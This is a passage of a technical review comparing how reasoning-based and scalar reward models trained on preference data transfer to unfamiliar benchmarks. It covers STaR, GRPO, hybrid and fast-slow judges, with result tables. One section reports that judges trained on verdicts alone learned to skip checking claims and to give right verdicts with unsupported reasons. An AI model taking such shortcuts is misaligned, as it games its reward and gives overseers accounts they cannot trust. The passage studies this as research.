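In 2024, Mahan and colleagues had already trained a model close to the first of these two, on different data. Their PairRM baseline puts a scalar head on a Llama model that reads both responses together. On RewardBench it scored below a verdict-token model with the same base model and training pairs, so pairwise input alone probably doesn't produce the whole gap. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) found almost no in-distribution difference between scalar heads that read one response and those that read two.

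Mahan and colleagues mainly studied judges that reason in writing, and much of the claim about transfer comes from their results. In their abstract, they report a 10 to 45% advantage over Bradley-Terry models on out-of-distribution tasks.

### Where the analyses come from

All the models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simplest generative model learns to predict only the verdict token. The other generative models write an analysis first. Preference data contain no analyses, so the training procedure has to produce them.

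STaR-SFT adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. The judge reads a pair, writes an analysis and gives a verdict. If the verdict agrees with the annotator's choice, the analysis becomes a training example; otherwise it is discarded. The judge then learns to imitate the remaining analyses by next-token prediction, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Mahan and colleagues divided the training data into three parts and ran one round on each, always sampling analyses from the latest version of the judge.

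STaR-DPO keeps the failures too. It matches an analysis $a^+$ that ended in the right verdict $v^+$ with an analysis $a^-$ that ended in the wrong verdict $v^-$, and applies the DPO loss to the two. With $q$ for the judge's whole input and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the judge before training,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+, v^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+, v^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^-, v^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-, v^- \mid q)}\right)$$

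Phrases common to good and bad analyses affect both ratios similarly, so their effects largely cancel and the training signal comes from the differences between the analyses.

In the remaining variant, which Mahan and colleagues call post-rationalization, a model sees the annotator's choice and explains it. The prompt ends with an instruction such as "Explain why response A is better than response B." The judge then trains on the explanation and the verdict, without the choice in its input. This method is useful because it yields a training example for every pair, including those the judge would have got wrong.

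### Results after training on general chat

Their first experiment trained on UltraFeedback and used RewardBench as the OOD test.

| Model | UltraFeedback (ID) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge, verdict only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| Zero-shot judge with reasoning | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Bradley-Terry and PairRM | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Verdict token only | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 |
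| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Writing an analysis before the verdict raises an untrained judge's accuracy by about 15 points on each test. The paper also reports a second RewardBench score for the zero-shot reasoning judge, 75.2%, without explaining the difference. The benefit is much smaller after preference training, because training the verdict token alone raises RewardBench accuracy from 60.6% to 78.9%. The 60.6% also weakens one explanation of GRAM's results, that the pretrained output layer can judge well from the start, because at least for this base model, judgments are poor without either written reasoning or training.

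STaR-SFT performs almost the same as the zero-shot judge. Ye and colleagues independently found the same with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, using private data from a Chinese company. Training the model to imitate correct judgments raised accuracy only from 53.6 to 54.6% on creative writing, from 63.4 to 64.2% on mathematics and from 61.7 to 63.5% on code. DPO on right and wrong judgments raised it to 72.4, 85.0 and 70.1%, slightly above a scalar model trained on the same preferences. They argue that a correct judgment may blame logical errors in the first answer for one pair and in the second answer for another, so a model that imitates both learns how to word such criticisms but little about when they are true.

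STaR-DPO's 3-point lead over the verdict-only model on RewardBench comes mostly from the safety section. The two models perform comparably on the other three sections, which cover ordinary chat, trick instructions and reasoning. On safety, STaR-DPO scores 91.0%, and the best trained model without reasoning scores 81.8%. If the four sections count equally, safety contributes at least 2.3 of the 3 points.

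### How much of the lead is voting

Every generative score in that table is a majority vote over 32 samples. The paper's appendix also gives STaR-DPO's accuracy with a single analysis, for each of its three training rounds:

| STaR-DPO | UltraFeedback, one analysis | UltraFeedback, 32 votes | RewardBench, one analysis | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
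| Round 2 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Round 3 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |

The headline 81.9% comes from voting over multiple analyses by the second-round judge. With one analysis, the second-round judge scores 78.5% and the third-round judge 79.2%, compared with 78.9% for the verdict-only model. On a test of RewardBench's size, differences this small are noise. Mahan and colleagues write that voting adds 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench, but don't name the model. STaR-DPO is the best match, with gains of 1.5 and 3.4 points in round 3. The corresponding gains they report for their second experiment, 4.6 and 4.9 points, also fit this model closely.

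The single-analysis comparison is somewhat unfair to the reasoning judge. Suppose its analyses of a given pair end in the right verdict with probability $p$. One random analysis is right with probability $p$, but a majority vote over many analyses is almost always right when $p$ exceeds one half. The verdict-only model's score already has the benefit of voting, since a vote over its sampled letters picks the more probable letter, which a single pass could also identify. Mahan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which keeps all of the model's randomness. Always taking the most probable next token might have given a better single analysis, but they don't report that.

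This experiment supports combining reasoning with voting, but it doesn't show that a single written analysis improves transfer. In distribution, the single-analysis judge is 1 to 2 points behind the verdict-only model, so the gap between them changes by at most about 2 points out of distribution.

### Results after training on mathematics and code

The second experiment gives much stronger evidence of a difference in transfer. Mahan and colleagues trained the same set of models on UltraInteract, a collection of multi-turn solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems. The scalar models reached about 94% in distribution and STaR-DPO reached 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the order reversed. The Bradley-Terry model scored below 50%, the verdict-only model 70.8%, the zero-shot judge 76.6% and STaR-DPO 87.2%. The gap between STaR-DPO and the Bradley-Terry model shifted by more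 than 40 points in STaR-DPO's favor.

Voting adds about 5 points to STaR-DPO's overall RewardBench score, so it can't account for the judge's 16-point lead over the verdict-only model on the reasoning section.

The Bradley-Terry model scored below the 50% expected from chance, so it must have picked up some cue in UltraInteract that points the wrong way on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues don't identify the cue. Linear heads don't always fail in this way. For example, the ones that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics did very well on RewardBench's mathematics problems. The collapse therefore has a lot to do with UltraInteract, and I expect STaR-DPO's advantage to vary a great deal with the training set.

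STaR-DPO training slightly lowered the judge's score outside reasoning tasks. On RewardBench's other sections, the score fell from 78.0% zero-shot to 75.0% after training. The scalar and verdict-only models scored lower still. In this experiment, the untrained judge was therefore the best choice for an evaluator with no data from the target domain.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Judges that trained on after-the-fact explanations did well on familiar data and badly elsewhere, and the RewardBench scores fell with every round. These are votes over 32 samples:

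| Round | UltraFeedback (ID) | RewardBench | UltraInteract (ID) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| 2 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 90.8 | 58.2 |

Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations are off-policy, meaning the judge would be unlikely to write them itself. A model that is given the correct verdict writes an argument for it, which normally differs from what a judge would write while working out the verdict. Fine-tuning can teach the judge to reproduce such arguments on pairs that resemble the training data. On unfamiliar pairs, its analyses drift away from those it trained on, and it hasn't been trained to reach a correct verdict from them.

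The experiment can't confirm this, because the after-the-fact judge also trained with a learning rate 20 times as high as the other models'. A high learning rate moves the weights further from their pretrained values, which could by itself improve the fit to familiar data and worsen performance on all other data.

The explanations may also train the judge to give its verdict too early. If a training text opens by declaring A better, the judge learns to give its verdict in the first few words, before the analysis that could inform it. The effect of voting after the third round on UltraInteract is consistent with this. Voting changed the judge's accuracy by less than 0.4 points on either test, as would happen if its 32 analyses nearly always reached the same verdict.

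Ye and colleagues also used after-the-fact judgments, with better results. For each pair, they gave the model one correct hint and one false hint, then trained it on the two resulting judgments with DPO. Leaving these judgments out cut in-distribution accuracy from 72.4 to 61.3% on creative writing and from 85.0 to 77.4% on mathematics. A version they trained on public data showed no sign of a collapse, scoring 87.1% on RewardBench's reasoning section, compared with 69.0% for the untrained model. One possible reason is that the model wrote both judgments to justify an answer it had been given, so the preferred and rejected texts share this habit and DPO does little to reinforce it.

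### Learning from another model's reasoning

Mahan and colleagues tested the off-policy idea more directly by varying the source of the first round of analyses for STaR-SFT. In later rounds, the judge was trained on its own analyses, except in the last row, where GPT-4 wrote all of them.

| Source of the first analyses | Round | UltraFeedback (ID) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the judge itself) | 1 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
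| | 2 | 67.7 | 77.6 |
| | 3 | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| | 2 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| | 3 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 62.9 | 69.6 |
| | 2 | 68.6 | 75.6 |
| | 3 | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 throughout | | 62.6 | 70.5 |

The GPT-4 rows fit the hypothesis. Training the judge to imitate GPT-4 made it worse than it had been without training, and two rounds on its own analyses then raised it above its untrained level. The 70B rows do not fit, because the round on another model's text did not lower the judge's RewardBench score, while the two rounds on its own text lowered it by almost 14 points, to 63.4%. Mahan and colleagues call this "somewhat worse generalization", which understates the drop. Each row reports a single run, so the drop could also be due to chance variation in training.

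GPT-4's analyses also hurt accuracy on familiar data, whereas the after-the-fact explanations had improved it, so "off-policy" covers at least two different failures. A judge can still learn from text it didn't write. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on synthetic rationales and found that this was enough for the verifiers to detect subtle errors in mathematics.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

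Both STaR variants check only the verdict, so an analysis can be wrong and still count as a success. In an example from Ye and colleagues, soldiers have laid 350 meters of line a day for three days and must finish the 2,000-meter line in two more. One answer correctly gives 475 meters a day, while the other miscalculates the remaining distance and gives 700. The trained judge picked the right answer, but its analysis called the wrong one "straightforward and accurate" and compared the two on presentation. According to GPT-4o's grading, the judge's analyses became more correct during training but agreed less often with its verdicts.

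Rewarding better analyses seems to help on unfamiliar data. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected eight judgments per pair from GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B. They scored each analysis on whether its claims were supported, whether it covered the important issues and whether it justified the verdict. Where all eight verdicts were correct, they trained the judge with DPO to prefer the best analysis to the worst. A Qwen3-8B judge trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench and 52.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdict correctness alone. A Llama-3.1-8B judge gained about as much. The study had no scalar model trained on the same data, so it doesn't show whether generative or discriminative reward models transfer better.

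### Later matched comparisons

Nobody appears to have repeated the STaR-DPO comparison with the same data and a single analysis per pair. The closest later test is in *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained every model from the same Llama base on the same 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset in which human annotators also explain their choices. One judge learned to write the annotators' explanations. A second learned from the short summaries of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and a third from its long internal reasoning. All three learned by imitation, and the scores below use one analysis per pair.

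| Model | HelpSteer2 (ID) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Short reasoning, human | 81.0 | 72.0 | 80.8 | 67.8 |
| Short reasoning, QwQ-32B | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Long reasoning, QwQ-32B | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |

Short reasoning brought no transfer advantage. The judge with human explanations leads the Bradley-Terry model by 5.4 points in distribution but by only 2.7 on RewardBench, so its margin falls by 2.7 points. On RM-Bench, the margin falls by 5.9 points. With short reasoning from QwQ-32B, the margin falls by 0.4 points on RewardBench and 1.3 on RM-Bench. The section scores on RewardBench also resemble those of Mahan and colleagues. The judge with human explanations beats the Bradley-Terry model by 11.6 points on safety and loses to it by 4.4 on reasoning.

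Long reasoning gives a very different result, raising scores by 8.1 points on RewardBench and 7.6 on RM-Bench, but by only 0.3 on HelpSteer3, whose prompts come from similar sources to the training data. The amount of computation doesn't explain the difference between short and long reasoning. Sixteen votes from the short-reasoning QwQ-32B judge used about 6,800 tokens per RewardBench pair and reached 79.3%, while one long analysis used about 2,300 and reached 85.4%. The long analyses were also written by another model, so they are another example of off-policy reasoning that transfers well.

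Ye and colleagues found that the benefit of written reasoning depends on the test. They altered part of a mathematics training set so that correct answers shared a format or were padded with repetition, then compared otherwise identical judges trained with and without written analyses. On a test set with the bias reversed, the reasoning judge did significantly better once the format bias affected more than 20% of the training pairs, or the padding more than 33%. On the original test set, the two judges performed about equally. They suggest this is because solutions to mathematics problems already include their reasoning, which leaves the judge less to add.

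Benchmark comparisons without matched base models suggest that written analysis helps mainly on reasoning tasks. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on long responses. Generative models beat classifiers on its mathematical reasoning questions, where most classifiers scored only around 70%, but top classifiers led on most other subsets. Training method also matters. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges trained with common reinforcement learning recipes are often unstable and frequently worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model.

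## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and hybrids with a scalar head

STaR-DPO trained a judge on analyses the judge had written before each round of training. With reinforcement learning, the judge instead writes new analyses throughout training and learns from those that reach the right verdict. Three papers applied this method to reward models in May 2025, and later work combined the resulting reasoning with the scalar head of a discriminative model.

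### How a judge learns from its own verdicts

All three papers used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For one preference pair, the judge writes a group of analyses, usually seven or eight, each ending in a verdict. A program compares each verdict with the annotator's choice and assigns a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then computes how much better each analysis did than the rest of its group:

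$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes every token of that analysis more likely if $A_i$, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Two safeguards limit how much one update can change the judge and how far the judge can drift from its starting point.

If six of eight analyses reach the right verdict, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each successful analysis gets an advantage of +0.54 and each failed one gets −1.62. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and that pair provides no training signal. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the judge gets right only some of the time.

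*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with DPO on the same 22,000 preference pairs. The DPO baseline was EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained in two rounds. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 68.1 to 73.4% on RM-Bench and from 30.2 to 42.0% on JudgeBench, though the gains were much smaller at 70 billion parameters. The RewardBench score also rose, but *J1* used that benchmark to choose its final model, so it isn't a clean test of transfer.

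### RM-R1, J1 and Think-RM

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, first trained Qwen2.5 judges to reproduce about 8,700 analyses by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About a quarter of Claude's first attempts reached the wrong verdict, so they gave OpenAI's o3 the right answers and had it rewrite those analyses. They then trained the judges with reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. They prompt the judge to classify each task as either chat or reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. The judge writes weighted criteria and applies them for chat, but for reasoning it solves the problem itself before evaluating the answers.

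Chen and colleagues did not train a scalar model on their data. Their closest control is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to give only the verdict. It scored 90.9% on RewardBench, 75.4% on RM-Bench and 65.9% on RMB, a benchmark covering 49 everyday scenarios. RM-R1 scored 91.4%, 79.1% and 73.0%. Much of its lead on RMB came from imitation, since a judge trained only to imitate the 8,700 analyses reached 72.0%. Some of those analyses were after-the-fact reasoning that o3 wrote with the answer in view, but including them did not cause a collapse like the one Mahan and colleagues saw.

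J1 is trained without the imitation stage, on synthetic pairs. A language model wrote the worse response to each of 17,000 real user prompts by answering a distorted version of the request. Another 5,000 pairs contrast right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Whitehouse and colleagues also had no scalar model trained on these pairs, but they trained a second judge that reads one response at a time, which helps test whether pairwise input explains GRAM's advantage. This pointwise judge writes an analysis and a score from 0 to 10. It scores the two responses in a pair separately and receives a reward of 1 when the better response gets the higher score.

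On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave tied scores to another 9.4%. Splitting the ties evenly gives 58.5%, close to the pairwise judge's 59.2% in one order and 58.4% in the other. On JudgeBench, the same calculation gives 61.7% for the pointwise judge, against 63.1% and 51.4% for the pairwise judge in the two orders. Whitehouse and colleagues prefer to count a pairwise judge as correct only when it is right in both orders, which puts the pointwise judge far ahead. By either count, a judge that reasons in writing gains little from seeing the two responses together. This weakens the case that pairwise input generally explains better transfer, although GRAM's models did not reason and could have depended on it more.

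Think-RM is the only one of the three with a matched scalar baseline. Hong and colleagues had QwQ-32B write ten long analyses for each pair and kept the longest one that agreed with the annotator, dropping pairs on which all ten disagreed. They trained a model to imitate the analyses they kept, which produced the long-reasoning judge described earlier, and then trained that judge with reinforcement learning on the same pairs.

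| Model (Llama 3.1 8B) | HelpSteer2 (ID) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Think-RM, imitation only | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| Think-RM, with reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 6.7 points in distribution, 0.9 on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues write that it substantially improved OOD accuracy, but in their results nearly all of the OOD gain came from imitating the larger model. The change in the gap relative to the Bradley-Terry model fell from about 8 points to about 2 on RewardBench, and from about 8 to about 1 on RM-Bench. The judge learned the preferences of HelpSteer2's annotators, which helped little on other data but didn't make it worse there. Its analyses on RM-Bench also shortened from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800.

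### Four trained models from one base

The most informative matched comparison comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. They trained four models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,201 prompts with ranked responses. The data cover general chat, mathematics, science and code, safety, and pairs designed to mislead a judge. One model is an ordinary scalar model, and another is a reasoning judge trained by reinforcement learning. The other two are hybrids, in which a scalar head takes a judge's written analysis as input. They also compared these models with the same base model without preference training.

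For the in-distribution test, Lee and colleagues report Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.6 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order. The other rows of the table are accuracies.

| Test | Untrained judge | Scalar | Generative | Multitask hybrid | LatentRM hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
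| In distribution ($\tau$) | 0.497 | 0.673 | 0.588 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| **RM-Bench, average** | 77.8 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| Chat | 69.6 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Mathematics | 85.0 | 71.1 | 90.9 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Code | 65.5 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 66.8 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| **PPE Correctness, average** | 67.2 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
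| Mathematics (MATH) | 89.0 | 76.1 | 85.6 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 61.7 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 56.9 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 53.2 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 55.4 |

In distribution, the scalar model beats the generative one on all five kinds of data. The difference in $\tau$ is smallest on general chat (0.649 against 0.586) and largest on safety (0.929 against 0.758). Averaged over all the test data, the difference corresponds to about 4 points of pairwise accuracy. On RM-Bench, the generative model leads by 5.6 points, a shift of about 10 points in its favor from the in-distribution result. On PPE Correctness, it still trails by 1.8 points, a shift of only 2 or 3.

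Nearly all of the generative model's lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics, where it is ahead by 19.8 points. It is ahead by 3.1 on chat and 1.4 on code, and behind by 1.7 on safety. Without mathematics, its average lead would be less than a point. On PPE Correctness, its 9.5-point lead in mathematics doesn't offset deficits of 9.5 points on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, and 11.8 on instruction following. Its lead on RM-Bench also comes mainly from cases where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

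Much of the mathematical advantage existed before any preference training. The untrained judge beat the scalar model by 13.9 points on RM-Bench's mathematics section and by 12.9 on MATH. Reinforcement learning then improved accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered it on all five parts of PPE Correctness, by 3.2 points on average. Mahan and colleagues' judge showed a similar pattern outside its training domain.

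Results for two DeepSeek models suggest that the trouble with code isn't specific to this experiment. Whitehouse and colleagues list the published PPE scores of a scalar and a generative reward model. Both have 27 billion parameters and were trained on 237,000 preference pairs, though the generative one was also trained on a large set of judgments. The scalar model scored 68.8% on the code benchmark MBPP+ and 66.0% on instruction following, compared with 50.1% and 59.8% for the generative model. The generative model was also 4.4 points behind on mathematics, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a lead there either. Whether it helps presumably depends on how well the base model can solve the problems.

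Lee and colleagues' comparison has several weaknesses. They trained each model once, with a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little. The scalar model reads one response at a time, while the generative model reads the whole list and scores every response. For PPE Correctness, they merged the five pairs for each prompt into one list of up to ten responses, although the generative model had trained on lists of at most eight. Keeping track of ten programs at once is hard, which could explain some of the loss on code.

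Data filtering may also have affected the result. Before training, Lee and colleagues removed the 40% of their examples that small networks could predict most easily from surface features of the text. Models can learn shortcuts from such examples, so a scalar model trained on the unfiltered data might have transferred even less well. The researchers filtered the in-distribution test set the same way, so it is harder than ordinary preference data.

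### A scalar head that reads the reasoning

In a hybrid, a language model called the generator writes an analysis $z$ of the prompt and responses $x$. A second network, the scalar model, reads $x$ and $z$. In Lee and colleagues' version, the generator ends its analysis with a numerical score for each response. The scalar model applies a linear head to its own hidden representation just before each score, and the head's output $s_i$ replaces the written score as the reward for response $i$.

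Earlier hybrids gave the scalar model critiques by a stronger language model, or trained the generator to imitate such critiques. The multitask hybrid in the table instead trains both networks on preference data, each with its own objective. The generator's reward is the rank correlation between its written scores and the correct ranking. The scalar model learns from the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists:

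$$p(y \mid x, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_{y_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_{y_j}}}$$

The formula treats a ranking $y$ of $k$ responses as a series of choices. The first factor is the probability of choosing the best response from the whole list, the second is the probability of choosing the next best from those that remain, and so on. With two responses, the formula gives the Bradley-Terry probability.

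Lee and colleagues' criticism of this setup is that the generator learns to write correct scores, which nobody uses. It should learn to write analyses that help the scalar model. Their own hybrid, LatentRM, therefore treats the analysis as a latent variable, an unobserved step between the input and the ranking. The aim is to make the correct ranking likely when averaged over the analyses that the generator might write:

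$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Training maximizes the right-hand side, which is easier to estimate from samples. It is a lower bound on the left-hand side because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Suppose the generator writes one of two analyses with equal probability, and the scalar model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.5 after the second. The left-hand side is $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$ and the right-hand side is −0.40.

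A standard method for latent variables would train a further model to write analyses with the correct ranking in view. Lee and colleagues decided against it, partly because such a model could invent a justification for any label. Their training loop has four steps:

1. The generator writes eight analyses for each prompt.
2. The scalar model reads each one and computes the log-probability of the correct ranking, which becomes that analysis's reward.
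3. The scalar model updates its weights to make the correct ranking more likely.
4. The generator makes analyses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

This reward is finer than one that only checks the verdict. If the scalar model gives the correct order of a pair a probability of 0.9 after one analysis and 0.6 after another, both analyses lead to the right verdict, so a 0-or-1 reward treats them as equal. LatentRM gives them rewards of −0.11 and −0.51, and if they are the only two in the group, their advantages are +0.20 and −0.20.

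LatentRM has the best average on every test in the table, and a chatbot trained on its rewards also beat one trained on the scalar model's rewards. But LatentRM leads the multitask hybrid by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. With one training run each, these differences could be due to chance. Most of the benefit comes from putting a scalar head on top of the reasoning, regardless of which reward is used to train the generator. Lee and colleagues give J1's PPE Correctness scores as 52.8% and 70.2%, but those are EvalPlanner's scores. The larger J1 scored 72.9%, slightly above LatentRM, though with about 17 times as many parameters.

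### Whether the head or the missing reasoning limits transfer

The hybrids help test whether the linear head explains the scalar model's weak transfer. If it does, adding one to a reasoning judge should hurt performance on unfamiliar data. The generative model and the multitask hybrid can be compared directly because their generators learn from the same reward, while the systems differ in how they turn an analysis into scores. Replacing the written numbers with a scalar head raised in-distribution $\tau$ from 0.588 to 0.706 and accuracy on PPE Correctness from 64.0% to 71.9%, while RM-Bench accuracy barely changed. The head therefore improved the fit to familiar data without hurting transfer.

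Adding reasoning to a scalar model helped more outside the training distribution than inside it. The multitask hybrid beats the scalar model by 6.0 points on RM-Bench and 6.1 on PPE Correctness, but by the equivalent of only about 1.7 points in distribution. This suggests that the scalar model transfers poorly because one pass over a response doesn't give its head enough information to score it well. On a mathematics problem, for instance, the hybrid's head can use a worked solution that the plain scalar model doesn't have.

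The evidence that reasoning helps is more confounded than the evidence about the head, because the hybrid also sees all the responses together, follows an instruction with criteria, and uses a second network of the same size. Lee and colleagues didn't train a scalar head on the full list of responses without any analysis, which would have shown how much these other changes contribute. Mahan and colleagues' PairRM, which was close to such a model, gained little from reading two responses at once.

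The two losses on PPE Correctness seem to have different causes. On MBPP+, the scalar head raised accuracy from 50.0 to 61.3%, slightly above the plain scalar model, so the analyses contained useful information that the written scores did not reflect. On instruction following, the head recovered only 4.0 of the 11.8 points lost, so the rest of the loss must come from the analyses or the long list of responses. Many of these instructions set conditions that a program can check exactly, and a written analysis may get them wrong.

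### Quick and slow verdicts from one model

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the differences that complicate the LatentRM comparison by training one set of weights to judge a pair in two ways. In fast mode, the model gives the verdict token "A" or "B" immediately. In slow mode, the word "tie" at the end of the prompt makes it write an analysis first. The fast mode has no linear head, so it is a generative model without reasoning, although the paper calls it scalar-style.

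Training began with the fast mode, using a Bradley-Terry loss on the probabilities of the two letters. Reinforcement learning then trained the slow mode. Both stages used 20,000 pairs from RM-R1's training data.

| Model | Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fast | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Slow | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
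| Qwen3-8B | Slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

With the weights, training pairs and pairwise input held constant, written reasoning adds 2.4 to 7.9 points. The extra training stage did not weaken the fast mode, whose accuracy changed by less than a point. There is no in-distribution test, however, so the gain could reflect better judging in general rather than better transfer. The JudgeBench scores also look higher than J1's partly because of how verdicts are counted. Wu and colleagues' error analysis covers 700 cases for 350 pairs, which indicates that they scored each order of the two responses separately, while J1's scores require a correct verdict in both orders.

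Reasoning also introduces errors. On RM-Bench, the 8B model's slow mode corrected a wrong fast verdict in 12.0% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 4.2%. On JudgeBench, the figures were 25.7% and 18.1%. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because Wu and colleagues sampled the analyses with some randomness, but a system that chose well between the two modes could still be more accurate than either alone.

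The system accepts the fast verdict unless two measures of confidence are both low. One is the difference between the probabilities of "A" and "B", and the other depends on how much probability goes to unrelated tokens. The 8B version averages 84.3% over the three benchmarks and generates 22.5% fewer tokens than slow mode alone, which averages 84.2%. Fast training also helped the reasoning, raising the 8B model's slow-mode score on RM-Bench from 83.4% to 88.2%.

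### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A reward that checks only the verdict does not constrain how the judge reaches it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as people. They used GPT-5 to split written explanations from HelpSteer3 annotators into separate points. Another language model then matched these points one-to-one with the judge's reasons. The score, called rationale consistency, is the share of human points that the judge also made.

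One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The annotator preferred response B to response A and gave four points. Three were faults in A, such as omitting the game's name and exceeding the character limit, and the fourth was that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3's reasoning included three of the four points, while o3-mini's included none and cited B's emoji and clear labels. The best of 19 leading models recovered only about 40% of the points made by human annotators.

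Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a judge on verdicts alone, made this worse. It lowered the judge's rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing, a domain outside its training data. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking a claim takes effort and often doesn't change the verdict, so the judge learned to skip it. Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means a model behaves well in training to protect some other goal. Their experiments show that the judge takes shortcuts and do not test for such a goal.

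Their remedy is to multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \text{AP}$$

AP stands for average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit when correct items come early in a list. Suppose the annotator made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons so far that match is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so AP is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. A wrong verdict makes the whole reward zero. A version that rewarded reasons alone failed because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its analysis.

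| Base model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Accuracy on both held-out benchmarks rose for both models. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its gains of 9.1 and 6.3 points are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain all four increases. A more serious objection is that the second reward contains more information. A verdict provides one bit per pair, while a list of human reasons also shows the judge what to look for, and this extra supervision might help even if the soundness of the reasoning had no effect. However, Sun and colleagues rewarded better analyses without using human explanations and still report consistent gains on out-of-distribution data in two model families.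 This favors the simpler view that better reasoning produces better verdicts on unfamiliar data.

Rationale consistency, the judge's agreement with human reasons, improved much less outside the training domain. It rose by 12.1 points over the untrained judge on HelpSteer3 but by only 1.4 on creative writing. Wang, Liu and colleagues did not train a scalar model on their pairs, so their results can't show whether rewarding the reasons widens the gap between generative and discriminative models.

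## Transfer to new subject domains and new answer-writing models

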